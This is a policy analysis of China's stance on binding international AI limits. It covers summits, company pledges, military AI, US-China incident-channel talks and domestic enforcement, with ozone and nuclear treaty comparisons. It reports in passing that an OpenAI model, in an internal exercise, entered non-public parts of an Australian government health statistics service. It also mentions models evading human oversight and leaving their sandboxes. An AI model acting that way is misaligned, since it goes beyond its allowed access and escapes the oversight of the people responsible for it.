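| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Declaration by 28 countries and the EU | Endorsed | No | No |
| UN resolutions on trustworthy AI and on capacity-building | March and July 2024 | General Assembly resolutions, passed without a vote | Co-sponsored the first, proposed the second | No | No |
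| Seoul Ministerial Statement | May 2024 | Declaration by 27 countries and the EU | Did not endorse | No | No |
| Blueprint for Action on military AI | September 2024 | Declaration by 61 countries | Did not endorse | No | No |
| Human control of nuclear weapons use | November 2024 | Shared position of Biden and Xi | Endorsed | No | No |
| Paris Statement | February 2025 | Declaration by about 60 countries | Endorsed | No | No |
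| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | August 2025 | General Assembly resolution, passed without a vote | Supported | No | No |
| Pathways to Action on military AI | February 2026 | Declaration by 35 countries | Did not endorse | No | No |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | July 2026 | Treaty | Signed; legislature voted to ratify | Yes, once in force | No limits on AI to check |
| US-China AI dialogue and incident channel | September 2026 | Matching government statements | Agreed | No | No |
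| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024 | Company pledge | Three Chinese companies joined | No | Partly, if companies publish their frameworks |
| Chinese industry alliance's AI safety commitments | December 2024 | Company pledge | 17 Chinese companies joined | No | No |

### The AI summits

At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, China, the United States and 26 other countries recognised that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident. They named cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns and agreed to study the risks together. On the summit's second day, a smaller group of governments and companies, which did not include China, agreed that governments should help test new models before release.

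At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU pledged to work out thresholds for severe risks, such as a model that helps someone build a chemical or biological weapon or that evades human oversight. Chinese officials attended the ministers' meeting but did not join its statement.

China did join the statement from the Paris summit of February 2025, which dealt mainly with wider access to AI, its energy use and its effects on work. The governments in Paris did not adopt the thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul to develop. The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement, and Britain complained that it had too little on global governance and national security.

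China signed the Paris summit statement but not the Seoul one, and the content of the two texts explains this better than Beijing's preference for governing AI through the United Nations, which its foreign ministry repeated on 28 September 2026. Both summits were outside the UN, but signing in Seoul would have required China to help decide which capabilities were too dangerous. China's relations with the two host governments may also have played a part.

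China was also absent when the United States, Britain, the EU and seven other members started a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024 to develop common tests. Chinese institutions announced a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, around the time of the Paris summit.

### What Chinese companies have promised

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company among them, and 01.AI and MiniMax joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework explaining which risks it would consider intolerable and how it would test for them. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below its own limits.

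The companies were supposed to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit. Several American companies did, but the three Chinese ones did not. Zhipu delayed the release of GLM-5.3 because of its hacking ability, which was consistent with the pledge. But the company had not published a threshold in advance, so outsiders could not tell whether the model had crossed one.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, signed separate commitments through the state-backed Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test models before release, protect data and disclose more about their models' limits. Far more of China's leading developers joined this pledge than the one in Seoul, but they did not promise to stop work on a model that proved too dangerous.

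### Military AI and nuclear weapons

A separate series of summits, known as REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), deals with AI in war. China endorsed the first summit's broad call to action in The Hague in 2023. In September 2024, 61 countries, including the United States, endorsed a more detailed Blueprint for Action in Seoul, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed the text, and both China and the United States declined.

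The 2024 Blueprint calls for human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. Two months later, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on narrower wording, that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Under the Lima wording, a military could let an AI system analyse radar data, conclude that an attack was under way and recommend a launch, as long as a person gave the order. The Blueprint would also keep people in control of the warning stage, where a false alarm would begin.

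The Lima statement is still the most specific limit on AI that Xi has accepted. Both governments included it in their own accounts of the meeting, so neither can easily deny having agreed to it. They can't verify each other's compliance, though, because the software runs inside secret nuclear command systems.

Nuclear risk came up again when Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, met on 19 November 2026. They declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said the declaration would not force any country to comply.

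### A treaty on autonomous weapons

Governments have come closer to a binding rule on autonomous weapons than on any other use of AI. These weapons choose and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Diplomats have discussed limits since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. They decide by consensus, so a single government can block a text.

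In April 2018 China called for a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. Its diplomats have since said they would support a legally binding agreement when conditions are ripe. The American and Russian governments have opposed a new treaty, so China's stated position is the most favourable to one among the three.

But the ban would cover very few weapons. In a 2022 working paper, Chinese diplomats divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which governments should ban, and "acceptable" ones, which stay under human control. An unacceptable weapon must have all five features in the table below. The ban would not cover a swarm of drones that picks out and attacks tanks without human approval if its operator could call it back.

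| Feature | Meaning | Does the drone swarm have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the whole task | Arguably |
| No way to terminate | Nobody can stop the weapon once it has started | No, the operator can recall it |
| Indiscriminate effect | Kills and maims regardless of conditions or targets | No, it attacks what it identifies as tanks |
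| Evolution | Learns by itself and extends its abilities beyond what people expect | No, its software stays the same in flight |

Under China's version of the ban, the swarm would be legal even though no person chose its targets. An army could also make a banned weapon legal by adding a way to switch it off. Commanders have little use for a weapon that they cannot stop and that cannot tell an enemy tank from a bus, and the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks. China could therefore accept its own version and give up almost nothing it might want to use.

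Other proposals would restrict much more. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects people cannot predict, and limiting where, when and for how long armies could use the rest. The drone swarm would probably fall under those limits, and a version that targeted soldiers would be banned.

China abstained in December 2023 when the UN General Assembly voted 152 to 4 to ask the Secretary-General for a report on autonomous weapons, although the resolution committed no government to a treaty. The United States voted in favour and Russia voted against.

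Governments would struggle to check compliance whichever definition they chose. It would be harder than counting missiles because inspectors cannot tell from the outside whether a drone needs a person's approval to fire, and a software update could remove that requirement overnight.

### The United Nations and the Shanghai organisation

Xi set out China's general position in the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, which called for AI to remain under human control and for every country to have an equal right to develop it. Chinese diplomats have done more at the UN to promote the second aim. Their main resolution there, in July 2024, was about helping developing countries build AI skills and infrastructure, and more than 140 countries co-sponsored it.

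In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed to create a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. The panel reviews AI research and cannot inspect laboratories.

In July 2026 China also launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang had proposed a year earlier. It aims to help poorer countries develop AI, create an ecosystem for open-source technology and share good practice in governance, according to *AI Under Heaven*, an Australian Strategic Policy Institute newsletter that cites the Party newspaper People's Daily.

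Roytburg (2026) notes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that none of the 29 countries that joined China at the launch is a major Western democracy. Pakistan is a founding member. ASPI observes that the members are neither the most powerful countries nor the most advanced in AI, and argues that this gives China more influence over the agenda.

The founding agreement creates no known duty to test models, report accidents or limit what companies train. The organisation might develop common safety standards later, since governance is one of its aims. Even a binding standard would have limited effect with the present members, because China would be the only member with many companies near the frontier and American developers would remain outside.

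Chinese ministries announced other international plans at the World AI Conference that week. The NDRC published an action plan for building AI capacity around the world, and MIIT published one for ethical governance. The CAC proposed international cooperation on trustworthy AI agents, including security measures throughout an agent's life, from design onwards. Xi promised new AI centres run with the African Union, the Arab League and a Latin American regional body, and 5,000 training places for people from developing countries. Only the CAC's plan dealt directly with the risk that an AI system might act outside its instructions, and it invited cooperation without imposing obligations.

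Many developing countries care more about access to AI than about limits on it, which helps explain why China puts access first. At a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026, Pakistan's foreign minister said people must keep control over AI, but Pakistan also warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg reads this as a reference to American chip controls. China also objects to those controls, so an organisation full of developing countries gives it allies against them as well as customers for its models.

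### From Geneva to Washington

Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Singer's *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, but the Chinese brought foreign policy specialists who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. The two governments issued no joint statement and held no second round under Biden.

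By May 2026, Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, thought the prospects had improved. Shanghai AI Lab had begun testing models for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had said its results resembled his own company's. Singer suggested starting with testing methods, such as how to organise teams that try to make a model misbehave. Each side would withhold its most sensitive techniques, including the specialised biology data it used. Singer also rejected any deal in which Washington relaxed chip controls in return for Chinese safety promises. Chinese officials had apparently wanted a similar bargain in Geneva.

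Trump visited Beijing that week. A few days later the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). It gave no date or agenda.

The talks began on 20 September in New York, where Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that could affect national security. Xinhua reported only that the two men had discussed issues relating to AI, according to the Associated Press (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent left chip export controls out of the proposal and that the Chinese side did not immediately accept it.

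China's commerce ministry later called this meeting the first dialogue on AI and said it took place under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The same senior officials were therefore negotiating tariffs and AI safety. Their direct access to their presidents may help a safety agreement, but combining the talks also makes it easier for either side to hold up the AI negotiations over a trade dispute.

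Xi arrived in Washington three days later. By the end of the visit both governments had announced an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

The American and Chinese announcements of the AI dialogue nearly matched. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) put the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese announcement put it "in November 2026". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House also reported that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese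 government kept writing "AI". The choice of word matters little unless someone uses it to narrow the agreement, since "super intelligence" could mean only the most powerful future systems, although Trump uses it for AI in general.

### The November dialogue and the incident channel

The dialogue due in November does not appear to have taken place. On 8 October China's foreign ministry declined to tell a reporter when it would happen or whether senior officials would attend. Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later the governments had not announced a date.

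By early December neither government had publicly reported a meeting. They may have met confidentially, but that would be unlike how they have handled their other talks. For example, the commerce ministry announced on 19 November that a new US-China trade board had met by video six days earlier, as Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen that day, but their meeting lasted about an hour and also covered trade, Taiwan and Iran, and neither side described it as the promised dialogue.

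Neither Washington nor Beijing has published a threshold for the incident channel. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements do not explain who would staff the channel, what counts as a reportable incident or what the other side should do after a warning. Bessent's account of the agenda included testing before release and human authority over important decisions, which China's public summary did not mention.

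In June 2026, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached records about individual patients. If a Chinese company's model did the same to a foreign government's system, Beijing would have no reason to alert Washington under a reporting threshold based on damage, but would have to under one based on behaviour, such as a model leaving the environment its developers had set for it.

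Even without agreed criteria, a channel could be useful in an emergency because officials would know whom to call if an AI system in one country began attacking banks in the other. But the receiving government would have to decide quickly whether it was facing an accident or an attack disguised as one. Christopher LaRoche made this point in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, comparing the channel with Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow and warning that a technical failure could look like an attack. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, thought cooperation might start with limited exchanges of nonsensitive technical information.

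The channel depends on each government reporting honestly on itself, and it gives neither side a way to verify what the other is doing. Beijing would have to learn of an incident from a Chinese company and then choose to tell a rival about it. If it stayed silent, Washington would find out only if the effects reached systems it could observe.

### Two accounts of the Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and their governments gave different accounts of what they had agreed about AI. Trump told NBC that both leaders favored "minimum guardrails" but had not defined the minimum, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve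 humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Neither point is in the official Chinese account, which Xinhua published in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

| Subject | American officials, in interviews | Chinese official account |
|---|---|---|
| "Minimum guardrails" | Both leaders wanted them; neither defined them | Not mentioned |
| People in military decisions | Both leaders agreed that people must be involved | Not mentioned |
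| Human control of AI | Mentioned only for military use | Xi said AI must always remain under human control |
| Next step | None described | Xi called for closer communication and coordination on AI security risks |

Bessent also described the military agreement in three ways. The first was that people should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and the second was that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Later in the interview, Bessent described it as covering only the launch of a "major military operation". A drone that picks out and destroys one truck makes a military decision but does not launch a major operation, so the broadest version would require a person to approve the strike and the narrowest would not.

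Xi may have agreed in the meeting, and Chinese officials may have left this out of their account, perhaps because their armed forces had not approved the wording. Or Trump and Bessent may have read more into Xi's general remark about human control than he intended. In either case, Beijing has not publicly accepted the American version. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons is better established because both governments put the same commitment in writing.

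The American version would also commit Beijing to less than it appears to if Chinese officials interpreted it in line with their position on autonomous weapons. They accept highly autonomous weapons that people keep under control, so a commander who launched a swarm and could recall it might satisfy both governments' descriptions. Nine days after the summit, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

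### Washington's opposition to global rules

Trump and Xi disagreed publicly about international AI rules. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he accepted that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on security risks, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In September, Trump had told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

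Before meeting Xi that month, Trump also posted that AI should stay "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Xi's public remarks don't support that claim. In July he had called for shared governance rules and technical standards, and hours after Trump's post he spoke at the White House of a responsibility to keep AI under human control. But a government can call for shared rules without offering to accept any particular one, and the Chinese accounts of these meetings include no proposal by China to limit its own developers.

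American chip policy made agreement harder. On 16 November, the Commerce Department announced new restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, which took effect three days later, on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. They extended licensing requirements to chips in data centres outside China that rent substantial computing power to Chinese companies. Bessent argued that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to stay ahead. He added that the military understanding had nothing to do with this competition.

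Chinese officials are unlikely to separate the two so neatly. Relief from chip controls was one of Xi's main requests in September, and China's negotiators had raised the subject in Geneva two years earlier. On the day Washington announced the restrictions, a reporter asked foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning about an AI supply chain agreement between the United States and nine other countries. She said countries should not draw ideological lines in AI or form closed and exclusive groups.

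Some of the most specific proposals for binding rules have come from companies. At the Security Council in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that governments start with small agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify one another's commitments, and then set up a global warning system. Washington and Beijing have started with warnings, and neither has publicly offered the other any means of verification.

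## What enforcement at home says about commitments abroad

Beijing has mostly kept its dealings with its own AI companies separate from its dealings with foreign governments. Its domestic enforcement is evidence of whether it would accept binding international limits on AI only if a government ready to accept such limits would enforce its domestic rules differently from one that was not.

### The domestic cases compared

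| Case | Capacity | Priority | Willingness to be bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform crackdown, 2020–2022 | Strong: officials halted a $35 billion listing and collected a record fine | Financial risk, market power, personal data, the independence of private capital | Mostly untested, but Beijing let American inspectors see audit papers when Chinese companies faced delisting |
| Easing, 2022–2025 | Strong: officials relaxed the pressure while keeping their powers | Growth, jobs, catching up in AI | Untested |
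| Filing of AI services | Strong for public chatbots, weak for internal and downloaded models | Political content, then discrimination and consumer harms | Untested: foreign governments see only the published list |
| Campaigns, 2025–2026 | Strong against small services; leading developers faced mild penalties | Unfiled services, missing labels, pornography, fraud | Untested |
| Loss-of-control frameworks | Unknown, because no rule makes companies test for it | Rising in documents and speeches | Slight evidence against: a CAC official accused other countries of producing false test reports |
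| National security controls | Strong over companies and staff in China, uncertain over foreign buyers | Keeping valuable technology in Chinese hands | Some evidence against, unless officials exempt inspectors |

Companies nearly always obeyed once officials issued a formal order. Officials also changed policy quickly. The CAC's strict draft on generative AI lasted three months, and in 2026 officials moved in about three months from discussing whether to keep the strongest models in China to proposing automatic licences for open releases. The biggest policy changes, in 2020 and 2022, followed signals from the Politburo.

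The Chinese government can redirect its regulators without a vote or a court case, so it could carry out an agreement within weeks and stop just as quickly. Foreign governments could not count on Chinese courts or newspapers to reveal that it had stopped, so they would need their own ways to check.

The cases differ in how easily officials could detect an offence and in whether foreigners had a stake. In the dispute over audit papers, Beijing accepted outside inspection because its companies would otherwise have lost their American listings. In the Manus case, it faced no comparable threat and took the technology back. Two cases cannot establish a rule, but they suggest that Beijing considers what it would lose by refusing.

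### When an enforcement action is evidence

An event is evidence for a claim if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. The claim here is that Beijing would accept binding limits on the most dangerous AI, with outside checks, if Washington accepted the same ones. The effect of an event on that claim follows a simple rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 20 per cent chance gives odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. The prior and posterior odds are the odds before and after the event. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the event if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

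Every number in the table below is invented to show the method, starting from a 20 per cent chance that Beijing would accept.

| Event | Probability if Beijing would accept limits | Probability if it would not | Likelihood ratio | Chance of acceptance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The CAC fines a company over missing labels | 90% | 85% | 1.06 | 21% |
| Beijing makes developers report dangerous-capability tests | 40% | 10% | 4 | 50% |
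| Beijing introduces no such duty | 60% | 90% | 0.67 | 14% |

The labelling fine barely changes the estimate. Any Chinese government would want to know which videos are fake, whatever it thought of treaties, so the fine is about equally likely either way. For the mandatory report, the calculation is 0.25 × 4 = 1, or even odds. A government that intended to accept outside checks would need such reports. One that intended to refuse them would be slowing its best companies and creating records that foreigners might later ask to see, but it might still want the reports for its own safety, which is why the invented figure is 10 per cent rather than zero.

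If the rule had developers report only to the security services, a government opposed to foreign checks would have less reason to avoid it. Raising the probability that such a government would adopt the rule from 10 to 25 per cent cuts the ratio to 1.6 and the final estimate to 29 per cent.

Repeated enforcement of the same rules adds little to the estimate. Ten labelling fines would raise it to 31 per cent if each were independent evidence, but after the first fine, observers know that the CAC enforces its labelling rules and expect more fines whether or not Beijing would sign a treaty. The same applies to the more than 12 million items that the campaigns removed.

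Zhang argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that higher-ranking Chinese law is a more credible signal because more powerful people have to agree to it. During the trade war of 2018 to 2020, American negotiators pressed Beijing to change its national laws on technology transfer and intellectual property for a similar reason. By this reasoning, a duty to test for dangerous capabilities would be a more credible signal in a statute than in a departmental rule, and TC260's advisory frameworks are less credible signals than either.

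Choosing the two probabilities is the hard part. People who study the same Chinese enforcement record disagree about them because they disagree about why Beijing enforces its rules.

### Enforcement as political control

On one reading, Chinese AI enforcement protects the Party's control over information and provides almost no evidence about frontier safety. Much of the evidence for this reading comes from the advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC). HRIC (2026) cites a July study finding that Chinese technical standards treat departures from the Party's account of events as a security risk. The group also tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, which avoided questions about Xi Jinping, the Party and the military crackdown on the Tiananmen protests on 4 June 1989, but evaluated Donald Trump in detail.

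The filing standard fits this reading because it tests for political content but not for help with weapons. HRIC does not discuss treaties, but it fears that China's growing role in AI governance will make censorship look like a normal part of AI safety. If so, Beijing might sign a safety agreement while defining "safety" in a way other governments would reject.

Regulators also act for reasons other than political control. The rules on human-like AI services, which five agencies issued in April 2026, treat emotional dependence on a chatbot as a separate risk, according to a blog at the University of Cologne. Some political caution in models may also come from sources other than Chinese law. HRIC cites tests by Meta's Oversight Board in which ten leading models, including some from outside China, refused 34 per cent of requests to criticise politics in restrictive countries and 14 per cent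 in more permissive ones.

The better reply is that test accounts and the power to withhold a filing number, which officials built largely to control speech, would also work for other risks, such as help with cyberattacks. The political reading describes the priorities of the past few years well, but it does not show how Beijing would respond to an agreement on a danger that also threatened the Party.

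### Growth and rivalry first

Zhang argues that the Chinese government relaxes safety enforcement that would slow Chinese companies, because it has invested so much in them and fears falling behind the United States. In Zhang's account, the government therefore controls information strictly but regulates lightly elsewhere. Zhang sees the Interim Measures partly as a message to investors and officials that the state wants the industry to grow.

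The paper gives several examples from the first months after the Measures took effect. Within about two weeks, eleven companies had permission to launch. In November 2023 a Beijing court held that a picture made with an AI image generator could be copyrighted, and the judge said this would encourage people to use AI. By January 2024, according to Baidu's founder, Robin Li, Chinese developers had introduced 238 large models, of which only about 40 had approval. Many of the others could operate legally under the exemption for models not offered to the public.

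Zhang predicts that Beijing will respond decisively once a danger is clear, because failure would damage the Party's legitimacy, but that it may act too late, as Zhang argues it did with Covid-19 and the property market.

Some of the evidence is out of date, because since 2024 officials have run two nationwide campaigns and prosecutors have charged the founder of Alien Chat. But the mild treatment of ByteDance and the automatic licences for open releases are what one would expect if Zhang is right, so later events have not refuted the argument.

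The weaker step in the argument is the inference that a government lenient at home would refuse binding commitments abroad. A rule that binds only Chinese developers gives their American rivals an advantage, much of which a treaty binding both would remove. A government could therefore reject a limit that applied only to its own companies but accept the same limit in an international agreement. Zhang recommends cooperation and suggests that international rules could make up for weak domestic ones.

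This reply works better for some limits than for others. Neither side would give up much under a joint ban on helping people make pathogens. A joint freeze on more capable models would preserve the American lead, and *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Beijing has objected to measures that would restrict its ability to catch up. Both kinds of limit also require Beijing to believe it could detect an American violation.

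### Groundwork for real commitments

A more hopeful reading is that the filing system and the newer safety frameworks are a start on what a treaty would need. Any government that promised to control dangerous models would first have to know who was building them. Beijing already has the names of the responsible employees and access to the models, and since October 2026 it has also had a technology export register that covers some unreleased models. Pi and colleagues accept that later rules can build on a register, though they do not claim Beijing designed it for a treaty.

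In DigiChina's May 2026 collection of expert comments, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society says Chinese officials at first suspected that Anthropic's Mythos, a model that excels at finding software flaws, was American hype or a pretext for limiting Chinese access. Lee says they then began to worry that American companies could keep such tools to themselves while Chinese telephone networks and logistics systems remained exposed. That worry gives Beijing a reason to want rules on misuse and on communication in a crisis.

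Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes a related case for the incident channel that Washington proposed in September. Sun told Lim and Kok that the two governments would only need to recognise that both were vulnerable, and would not need to trust each other first.

Neither Lee nor Sun says that Beijing is ready for inspections. Lee expects officials to push the deployment of AI agents as a chance to leap ahead, which is in tension with strict rules. Drafters also removed the filing standard's passage on deception, self-replication and weapons, which a government preparing for commitments on those dangers would have had reason to keep.

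Governments that have the means to cooperate may also fail to use them. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, thinks the new channel is easy to set up but doubts that the two sides will use it effectively.

### A way to steady relations with Washington

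The newsletter Geopolitechs interprets the U.S.-China AI talks as being more about relations with the United States than about AI. Its article *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation in Geneva in 2024, while the CAC, MIIT and other agencies with technical knowledge had supporting roles. The article compares the talks to earlier ones on climate, which gave the two governments something to cooperate on when they disagreed about much else.

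The September 2026 talks fit this, since they took place within the trade negotiations. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, calls chips the most practical and easily verified test of both sides' sincerity about AI. If Chinese officials share this view, they will judge an AI agreement partly by what Washington gives up on trade.

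If this reading is right, talks will stop when relations worsen, as they have in nuclear diplomacy. In July 2024 Beijing suspended its arms control consultations with Washington to protest American arms sales to Taiwan, although the nuclear dangers had not changed.

The talks probably began for diplomatic reasons, but a diplomatic motive can still produce a serious agreement. Washington and Moscow signed their first agreements limiting nuclear weapons in 1972 partly to improve relations, and each could check the other's missile launchers by satellite. The American aim in the AI talks is also modest. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May that the protocol should keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists. Beijing could keep a promise like that mainly by policing its own companies, which it does well.

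### A banned gas from eastern China

The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, provides a test outside AI because Beijing accepted a binding limit, Chinese factories broke it, and outsiders found out. The treaty required developing countries to stop producing CFC-11, an ozone-depleting gas used to make insulating foam, by 2010. China told the other parties that it had complied.

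CFC-11 leaks from old foam for decades, so scientists expected its concentration in the air to fall steadily, but from 2013 it fell more slowly than expected. Stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan recorded the gas in polluted air arriving from the Chinese mainland. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* explains how researchers then ran weather data through computer models to work out where the air had come from. The main sources were Shandong and Hebei provinces.

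The figures below, in tonnes a year, come from NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers* (2021). NOAA is the American government's ocean and atmosphere agency, which runs one of the two global monitoring networks.

| Period | Eastern China | World |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 7,200 ± 1,500 | 56,000 ± 10,000 |
| 2014–2017 (world: 2014–2018) | 15,000 ± 4,000 | 70,000 ± 10,000 |
| 2019 | 5,000 ± 1,000 | 52,000 ± 10,000 |

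In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that it had secretly bought foam chemicals from Chinese suppliers and found CFC-11 in them. According to *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang 2024), Chinese delegates denounced the report as "baseless accusations" at a treaty meeting, though officials had already begun to investigate the companies it named. Officials inspected 1,172 companies from August to October. In November China admitted to the treaty's other parties that its monitoring system was "extremely weak". It ran a second nationwide campaign in 2019.

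The inspectors identified CFC-11 at ten companies and seized 29.9 tonnes at two illegal production sites (Hou, 2019, *'Impossible' that large amounts of ozone-harming CFC-11 used*). The seizure was less than half of one per cent of the extra emissions the foreign stations had measured, which were about 7,000 tonnes a year. In May 2019 a centre under the environment ministry still said that large-scale use was impossible, relying on an industry association's sales figures for legal chemicals.

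Emissions nevertheless fell below their earlier level. Yang credits the two campaigns. However, NOAA's evidence, based on measurements of related chemicals, suggests that illegal production was already declining during 2017 and 2018, and the first campaign began only in August 2018. Enforcement probably helped to end the violation, but it may not have started the decline.

The CFC-11 case shows that enforcement actions can be poor evidence of compliance. Between 2010 and mid-2018, Chinese officials brought 14 cases involving CFC-11 and destroyed 84 tonnes. An observer in 2017 could have cited such cases as proof that Beijing was keeping its promise, even though emissions from eastern China had roughly doubled. The air samples, which Chinese officials could not control, revealed the violation.

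The treaty also gave other governments some leverage. Its fund pays developing countries to switch to safer chemicals, and Yang describes China as a beneficiary. Japan questioned whether it could keep paying as much if the illegal production continued. The parties then included the fund in their review of that production, which made financial penalties possible, according to Climate Home News' *China faces pressure over illegal greenhouse gas production*.

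*CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* estimated that the region still released about 7,600 tonnes a year of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11. Factories may still use it to make other chemicals, so these emissions do not prove a new violation. Yang adds that monitors detected rising levels of two other controlled gases in 2023 and 2024, which again drew attention to China.

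### The nuclear talks Beijing declined

In 2020 the Trump administration invited China to join the United States and Russia in talks on limiting nuclear weapons. Beijing refused because the other two arsenals were many times larger. Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the foreign ministry, said China would gladly take part if the United States reduced its arsenal to China's level. When Trump raised the idea again in August 2025, the ministry called it unreasonable and unrealistic. By outside estimates, China had about 600 warheads at the start of that year, nearly double its 2020 total, compared with roughly 3,700 in the American military stockpile and 4,300 in the Russian one.

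Xi's November 2026 declaration with Trump and Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but included no limits. Beijing has therefore moved towards discussing these risks while still avoiding limits.

As with the nuclear test ban, this refusal has nothing to do with capacity. The Chinese leadership could stop building warheads far more easily than it could find every foam factory in Shandong, yet it accepted limits on foam chemicals and refused limits on warheads. Predicting its treaty policy from its control at home would have given the wrong answer in both cases.

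### Which case AI resembles

| | CFC-11 | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would have to obey | Mostly small private factories | The armed forces | Private developers, state laboratories and the armed forces |
| Cost of a limit to Beijing | Low: substitutes existed, and foreign money helped pay for them | High while rivals have larger arsenals | Low for a ban on help with pathogens, high for a cap on general capability |
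| What outsiders can detect | Gas in the air over Korea and Japan | Missile silos, but not the number of warheads | The abilities of released models, but not of internal ones |
| China's position | Largest producer | Far behind two rivals | Slightly behind one rival |

Limits on the strongest AI models look more like the nuclear case. They would restrict a technology that Beijing considers essential to its power, and China would be accepting them while it is behind. An internal model also emits nothing that a foreign monitoring station could detect in air samples. Chinese officials could repeat, almost word for word, Fu Cong's argument that the Americans should come down to China's level first.

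A narrower agreement on released models would be closer to the ozone treaty. Developers would do most of the complying, and foreign laboratories could test their models, most easily the open-weight ones. Like the air samples, these tests could give other governments evidence that did not come from the Chinese state.

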